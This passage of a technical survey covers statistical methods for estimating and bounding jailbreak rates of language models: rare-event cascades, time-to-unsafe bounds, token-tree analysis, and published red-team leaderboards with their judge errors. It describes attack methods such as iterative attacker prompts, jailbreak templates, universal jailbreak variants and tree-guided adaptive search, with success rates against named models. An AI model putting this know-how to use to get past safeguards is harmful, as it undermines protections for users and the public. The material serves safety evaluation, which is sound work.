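A cascade estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score for how close each attack comes to success. The tester draws N attacks and keeps the highest-scoring 10%, which sets a threshold score. The tester then makes small changes to the kept attacks to produce N new ones, all above that threshold, and repeats the selection. If the fourth threshold is the score at which attacks succeed, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

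In the best case, where the attacks at each level are independent, each step adds 9/N to the squared relative error. Four steps with 3,600 attacks each give a relative standard error of 10%, so 14,400 attacks replace the million direct trials. Real cascades need more because modified copies of the same survivor resemble one another. *SCARCE* gives a rough requirement of 100,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with ten million direct trials.

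A poor score causes the same kind of failure as a poorly chosen steered model. If nine tenths of the jailbreaks use a technique that the score ranks low, the first cut discards them and the cascade converges on 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The initial 3,600 attacks would contain at least one of the missed jailbreaks only 28% of the time, and the tester would notice it only by judging all the attacks, not just the high-scoring ones. This is another case of the unseen attack regions problem, because no later step returns to the attacks discarded in the first.

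Engineers usually design the score by hand, from knowledge of how a structure or machine fails. Jailbreaks offer no obvious measure of closeness, so *SCARCE* learns one from examples. It takes the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe, and scores each response by its position along the direction in which these activations vary most. A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak. The method therefore estimates the probability of a high score and multiplies it by

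C = precision / recall,

where precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. Both come from labelled examples. If those examples lack a whole class of jailbreaks, the measured recall will be too high and the estimated rate too low.

The experiment used 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. An attacking model revised its prompt over 20 turns against Llama-3.1-8B, and a response counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which is far too often to test a method for rare events. To simulate rare jailbreaks, the researchers assumed that only a fraction η of users attack and multiplied the measured rate by η. With η at 1 in 1,000, this gives rates between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

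The estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the data cannot confirm such close agreement. Agreement is also expected algebraically because, by Bayes' rule, C equals the jailbreak rate divided by the rate of high scores. If a team measures C on the same data as the reference rate, and the cascade estimates the rate of high scores correctly, multiplying the two gives the reference rate however bad the score is. The experiment therefore tests the cascade's arithmetic better than its ability to find unknown jailbreaks.

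The error depended heavily on C when the type of attack changed. On jailbreaks made by an algorithm that optimises added text, the error was about 42% with the old calibration and 2.93% after recalibration. To recalibrate for a new attack, a team would first need labelled examples of it succeeding.

*SCARCE* has a guarantee, based on Ville's inequality, that holds wherever the cascade stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true probability, or 20 times for δ = 0.05. This limits only overestimates. An estimate of zero would always satisfy the guarantee, so it provides no upper bound on the jailbreak rate.

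*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses adaptive rare-event sampling, but searches among a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. The small steps of a cascade are difficult to make in text, which changes in whole tokens, but activations can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

### How long until the first unsafe answer

A tester can predict how many answers a prompt will produce before one is unsafe, instead of estimating a rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower bound on this number for each prompt. With a target of 90%, the actual number should be at least the bound for nine new prompts in ten. If a prompt's answers are independent and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, the ideal bound is about 105, because an unsafe answer appears within the first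 105 about 10% of the time.

Many prompts will produce no unsafe answer before the testing budget runs out. Medical statisticians call such data censored, as when a trial ends before some patients have relapsed. Ignoring the censored prompts, or treating the last answer to each as its first unsafe one, would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Davidov and colleagues first train a program to predict the waiting time from a prompt's text. They then correct its predictions by conformal calibration, a method that uses fresh data to adjust a predictor so that its bounds hold with a chosen frequency, even if the predictor is poor. For each calibration prompt, they run the model up to a predicted waiting time with some probability π, and otherwise not at all. They weight each run by 1/π to make up for similar prompts they skipped, and choose the probabilities to keep these weights small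 while staying within the budget.

In a test of this method, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million answers to 99,442 sentence openings from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts, and a program labeled the toxic ones. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. The uncalibrated predictor was too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

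The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It subtracts from the 90% a margin of

√[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n],

where n is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest possible weight and δ is the accepted chance of an unrepresentative calibration set. For the roughly 19,900 calibration prompts in the experiment and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.2 percentage points if γ is 1 and 17.6 if γ is 10. To bring it down to 0.1 points, a team would need at least 21 million calibration prompts. The method can therefore flag prompts that need closer checks, but it can't cheaply show that fewer than 1 prompt in 1,000 will fail before its bound.

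The 90% is also an average over prompts. If a developer picks the prompts with the highest bounds because they look safest, the bounds may hold for fewer than 90% of that group.

### Conversations and agents

The waiting-time guarantee holds even if the answers to one prompt depend on each other in any way, as when an attacker revises a request after every refusal. Only the prompts must be independent draws from one source, as in cluster counting. But the tester must fix the length of each run without looking at the answers. Abandoning a conversation because it seems safe would invalidate the calibration.

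*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends the framework to conversations, counting interactions and dividing the budget between conversations dynamically. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the same kind of count to AI agents whose tasks arrive one after another. At each step, the record contains all earlier actions and their results, and a checking program decides whether the event has happened. Before each task, the method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps until success. It then decides at random whether to follow the task up to that bound, and uses the result to adjust the next prediction. Any unused budget carries over to later tasks.

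When the method doesn't follow a task, it fills in a predicted chance that the bound would have failed. It then applies an opposite correction to the tasks it does follow, which cancels the prediction's average effect, so a bad prediction adds noise but no bias. In experiments with software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, the bounds held close to 90% of the time, which was the target. They were also tighter than those from a method that corrected for censoring but didn't fill in predictions.

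The guarantee covers only the average over the tasks that actually arrived, so the tasks don't have to come from a fixed distribution. Freedman's bound for adaptive attackers has the same restriction. The guarantee also subtracts several margins, one of which is 7.8 percentage points after 1,000 tasks at the 5% level, even if the tester follows every task to its bound. Maor Lotan and colleagues propose using the framework for unsafe actions as well, but their experiments measure only how long agents take to succeed.

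*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests agents over several turns, counts the attack strategies tried before the first jailbreak. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored medical data. If n_s requests are unbroken before strategy s and d_s of them break on it, the estimated share that survives the first t strategies is the product of (1 − d_s/n_s) over those strategies. The estimator is useful when some runs stop early for unrelated reasons. If every run has the same maximum number of strategies, as in this study, the product equals the share of requests still unbroken. The estimator does not predict survival beyond that maximum.

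### Exploring the answers a model did not give

A team with access to a model's token probabilities can also calculate the chance of some answers without sampling them. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) build a tree of possible openings to an answer. At each step they keep the most probable next token, and also the second most probable if the first has less than 99% of the probability. After eight tokens the tree has at most 256 branches. A judge labels each branch, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones to get what they call bounded harm reachability. They count the probability of the discarded branches as unknown.

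The experiment tested four models on 100 harmful requests. When each model always chose its most probable next token, none complied with any request. The trees showed large differences, as did trees built after applying 18 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | Requests broken by at least one template | Harmful probability, worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 100% | 90.6% |
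| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 76.7% | 14.4% |

Mistral's harmful probability was about fifty times that of the Qwen models on plain requests, but lower than that of either Qwen model under the worst template. A low harmful probability on plain requests therefore does not indicate that a model will resist jailbreaks.

To check whether the trees predict real outcomes, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each combination of 30 requests and 18 templates, and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between harmful probability and measured success rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. For each request, the template with the highest harmful probability succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a template chosen at random.

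An adaptive attack also used the trees to choose which prompts to develop further. On Llama-3.1-8B, a search guided by a judge succeeded in 57% of runs, and one guided by the trees succeeded in 58%. At least one of the two succeeded in 78% of runs, but running both takes twice as many attempts.

The calculation gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful beginning, as long as the judge is right. For an upper bound, a team must add the probability of everything the tree leaves out. If the retained tokens cover 99% of the probability at all eight steps, the tree leaves out up to 7.7%. If the limit of two tokens reduces coverage to 95% per step, it leaves out up to 34%. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, the tree could lose no more than about 1 part in 8,000 at each step, even if it contained no harmful branch. Longer answers make this harder. With 99% coverage per token, a tree 500 tokens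 deep is guaranteed to include only 0.7% of the model's possible output by probability.

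## What published red-team results can and cannot bound

Outsiders rarely have access to the token probabilities of leading models, so they depend on the results testers publish. To turn a published result into an upper bound on the jailbreak rate, they need to know what the testers counted as a trial and how many trials were independent.

### What current records count as a trial

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a red-teaming company, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's overview lists the rates without error bars or the sample sizes needed to calculate a bound. If 1.4% stood for 7 successes in 500 independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 2.6%. For 70 successes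 in 5,000 attempts, it would be 1.7%. To detect the difference between Astra's 1.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% with 80% power, a tester would need roughly 2,800 independent attempts at each model.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts larger units on its AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues test combinations of techniques, or variants. They call a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks. To save money, they first try each variant on eight requests per domain and drop it from any domain where it succeeds on fewer than four. The remaining variants must succeed on half of 24 further requests before they are tested on the full set.

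The leaderboard reports what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which depends on how cost is defined. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also models an attacker who pays to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, and corrects for near-duplicates among the successes. This raises the cost to $206, or to $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screen.

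*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 96. A model with 96% on both would get the same score, although it complies with four times as many harmful requests. A score of 96 could therefore mean that a model complies with anywhere from 0 to 6% of harmful requests. The company tests closed models through the developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so some scores include the effect of a product's filters and others measure the model alone.

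Developers' system cards, which accompany model releases, sometimes report the severity of jailbreaks instead of their frequency. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common severity scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the scale to the ratings for software vulnerabilities. A team can use severity grades to bound a rate by counting only the jailbreaks above a grade that it fixed in advance. If 1,849 independent prompts produce no critical jailbreak, the rate of critical jailbreaks is below about 0.16% with 95% confidence, however many minor ones occurred.

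A published rate can also describe more than one model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 route requests they detect to an older model, Opus 4.8. A red-teamer who attacks Fable 5 with such requests is therefore also testing the classifiers and Opus 4.8.

### Bounds from published counts

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random variants and 500 assembled by an expert, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table shows how the resulting bound depends on which other attacks it is meant to cover.

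| Attacks to cover | Effective number of independent draws | 95% upper bound on the share that are universal |
|---|---|---|
| Random variants from the same pool | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Variants with new core strategies, if ρ is 0.2 | about 105 | 2.8% |
| Variants with new core strategies, ρ unknown | 23 | 12.2% |
| Further variants by the same expert | 500 | 0.60% |
| Variants by other experts | 1 | 95% |

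A core strategy is the part of an attack that carries the harmful request. The pool has 23 core strategies, so each occurs in about 43 random variants. The second and third rows treat these strategies as independent draws from a wider population. That assumption is generous, because the testers picked them from publications, forums and their own work. The last row has a single draw because one experienced red-teamer specified all 500 expert variants.

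These bounds don't limit the attack success rate. If every variant had succeeded on three of its first eight requests in each domain, the test would have ended with no universal jailbreaks and a success rate of 37.5%.

Results on the weaker models show how much the choice of attacks matters. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert ones were universal; on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% and 46% were. By the transfer bound, the Grok result implies that the expert's selection differs from the random one by at least 1.6 nats. If another expert's selection differed from the random one by 1.6 nats, up to 39% of that expert's variants could be universal for Claude Fable 5, even though 1,000 random variants failed.

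Having found no universal jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues are also 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if any exists. But this is a bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend much less. If 0.30% of variants were universal, nearly one attacker in ten would find one for a tenth of the average cost or less. The $14,200 figure is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on both weaker models, so it reflects the size of the test and not any measured difference between them.

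All 1,500 variants are static, meaning nobody revised them in response to the model's answers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that single prompts and multi-turn conversations produced different rankings of the same closed models and a different picture of their tail risks.

Gray Swan's public competitions, which supply attacks for its benchmarks, have far more trials and far more clustering. For its newest competition, the overview lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. An attempt is one user message, so a message that only sets up a later one counts as a failure. The messages came from 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 achieved a break. If everyone had sent the same number of messages, these counts would imply a correlation of at least 0.08 between messages from the same person and a design effect of about 100. The 5.7 million messages would then be equivalent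 to at most about 56,000 independent ones, and the error bars would be about ten times as wide as under independence. People must have sent different numbers of messages, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect.

If each person's whole effort counts as one trial, the success rate is 26%. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points if the participants worked independently. This rate estimates the chance that a new participant from the same crowd would succeed against at least one of 26 models over a whole competition, rather than against any particular model.

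Small academic tests give weak bounds even without clustering. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 once each and had no successes, but the upper bound on the average success rate was still 5.8%. A rate of 0.7% per answer is well below that bound, yet it would be enough to break half of the requests within 100 attempts, which is the share their strictest judge recorded.

### When two success rates can be compared

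Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for drawing conclusions about safety or attack strength from a difference between success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate estimate its own quantity accurately. To check both conditions, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which population the harmful requests represent, and what the attacker can do.

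Their experiments show how a change in the number of answers can look like a change in safety. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and drew 49 answers to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose markedly with temperature. At higher temperatures, the models became less likely to comply with many requests, but more requests had at least a small chance of success, and 49 answers were often enough to include one. Changing the settings mostly did not make a single answer more likely to be harmful, although an earlier study had concluded from such data that some settings make models more vulnerable.

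In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported success rates on this model of 31% for plain requests, with one answer each, and 88% for the best jailbreak, with about 50 attempts. Many of the other methods scored much lower, mostly below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% has a margin of error of about 6 points, but repetition alone may explain much of the apparent advantage of the elaborate methods.

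Changing the attack budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared their rewriting attack with one that embeds the request in a fictional story. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 answers and the story attack had one. When they cut rewriting to a single search and both attacks had at most five answers, rewriting trailed by 50 points. Each rate came from 50 requests, so a measured rate of 32%, for example, has a 95% interval from about 20% to 47%.

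The same problem affects multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five of them on 159 requests with the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. The ranking changed substantially with the budget and the judge, and some methods lost much of their advantage when they had less room to search. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that keep inventing new ones. An inventive method's advantage in the final percentages may therefore come from extra attempts.

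A success counted in a published rate may also fail to recur. In the Beta distributions fitted by Feng and colleagues, random changes to the text succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini 15% of the time. After one success on a request, the next attempt at the same request would succeed 39% of the time. For the attack that adds text, the figures were 27% and 73%. Finding out whether an attacker can rely on a jailbreak therefore requires repeated tests of the jailbreaks that worked.

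Even equal budgets don't help if the requests are a poor sample of harmful ones. The comparison of 17 methods reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests shows mainly that the models answer ordinary questions about politics.

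### Judge errors in published tests

A judge can make one of two equally vulnerable models look safer, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model, it flags 76% of jailbreaks and 16% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other, it flags 90% of jailbreaks and 30% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 60%.

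A count of zero is especially sensitive to missed jailbreaks. If a judge misses 20% of them, a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a measured rate of 0.8 in 1,000. Ruling out a true rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence then takes 3,744 trials without a recorded success, compared with 2,995 for a perfect judge. In a more extreme case from Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier found no successes in 150 answers to the story attack, while a language-model judge counted 56, or 37%. The classifier's count would give an upper bound of 2.0% if the classifier were reliable.

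Timm and colleagues measured the errors of their own judge on 600 answers that people had labelled. It missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. The running example needs 3,920 trials at that miss rate and 4,493 at the 33% they measured for biology. These rates somewhat understate the judge's errors, because the team rechecked only the answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and so did not detect mistakes that the two shared. Before that review, the miss rate was 28.5%.

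How they chose the 600 answers matters more. For the two models that broke easily, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they picked about equal numbers of answers that the judge had flagged and had not flagged. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 were jailbreaks, as were 188 of the 194 flagged ones. In a full test, most answers may be unflagged. If the judge flags only 10% of answers, and the same shares of flagged and unflagged answers are jailbreaks, it misses 72% of all jailbreaks, and the running example needs about 10,800 trials.

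Missed jailbreaks also make it harder for an attack to qualify as universal. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a variant has to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology, a variant that always worked would have an expected measured rate of 67%. Ten expert variants still reached the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3, so the judge may miss fewer answers from the strongest attacks. Finding no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not rule out variants that work on most requests, though not on nearly all.

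Nobody knows how often this judge misses jailbreaks on the most resistant models. The team labelled 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the review, found no jailbreaks, so the sample can't be used to measure the judge's miss rate on these models. If the answers are independent, the human labels give an upper bound of 3.0% on each model's jailbreak rate without relying on the judge. The audit didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

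Unless a team reads the flagged answers, the judge's false alarms limit how low a jailbreak rate the team can detect. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% will flag about 69 of 2,995 harmless answers, and people can check those 69 in a day or so. Correcting for false alarms statistically is a poor substitute for reading the answers. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, a true jailbreak rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise the measured rate from 2.30% to 2.37%. Even if the team knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it would need more than 110,000 independent trials to rule out an increase that small. But the false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 4.4%.

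### Many hazards tested at once

The simplest correction for testing twenty hazards is to divide the 5% error probability equally among them. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,989 clean trials per hazard instead of 2,995.

There is no need to divide the error probability among the domains if the same random attacks are tried in every domain and none succeeds in any of them. Timm and colleagues tried each variant in all five domains, and none of the 1,000 random variants was universal in any domain for Claude Fable 5. This gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the chance that a random variant is universal in at least one domain. The rate in each domain can't exceed that chance, so the same bound holds for all five domains at once. Dividing the error probability would have given a bound of 0.46%.

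If the hazards have separate trials, a developer may accept a weaker guarantee that limits the false discovery rate. This is the average share of wrong conclusions among the positive conclusions a tester reports. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this guarantee to searches for behaviour patterns in AI models. It uses e-values. Like the value of an e-process when testing stops, an e-value has a mean of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

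For K hazards and a permitted false discovery rate α, the procedure ranks the e-values from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least

K / (kα),

and rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. For a safety claim, each hypothesis is that the jailbreak rate for one hazard is at least 1 in 1,000. After n independent trials without a success, the e-value can be (1/0.999)^n, and it falls to zero if any attack succeeds. The next table applies this to 20 hazards with α = 0.05.

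| Hazards without a success | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 3,688 |
| 5 | 4,380 |
| 1 | 5,989 |

If every hazard has a clean log, the correction requires no extra trials, but its guarantee concerns only an average. Suppose all 20 rates are exactly at the limit and the same hidden property of the model determines every outcome. Then all 20 hazards pass together in 5% of tests, and all 20 conclusions are wrong. A developer who cannot accept even one wrong conclusion about a hazard such as biological weapons should use the stricter correction for that hazard.

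Madras and colleagues had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models. Without a correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Spending half of the queries on fresh tests and applying the correction brought this share close to the target of 10%, but it also reduced the number of real patterns found by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

Some of that loss may come from the way the e-values are computed. Madras and colleagues convert an ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the hypothesis is true, with the formula

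E = κ p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a clean log needs 7,375 trials to reach an e-value of 20, compared with 2,995 for the direct formula above.

The basic procedure also requires setting a limit on the number of hypotheses before testing starts, and setting it too high makes every threshold stricter. Because red teams often think of new hazards during a test, Madras and colleagues developed a version called DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In exchange, the program that chooses what to test next receives only the broad range into which each e-value falls, and it must stop testing a hypothesis after a preset number of rounds or once the evidence is strong enough.

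The basic procedure's guarantee holds under any dependence between the e-values for different hazards. This suits red-teaming, where one template may work for many kinds of harm. But each e-value must itself be valid, so a team that reuses templates within a hazard must set n in the formula (1/0.999)^n to the number of independently drawn templates, not the number of trials.
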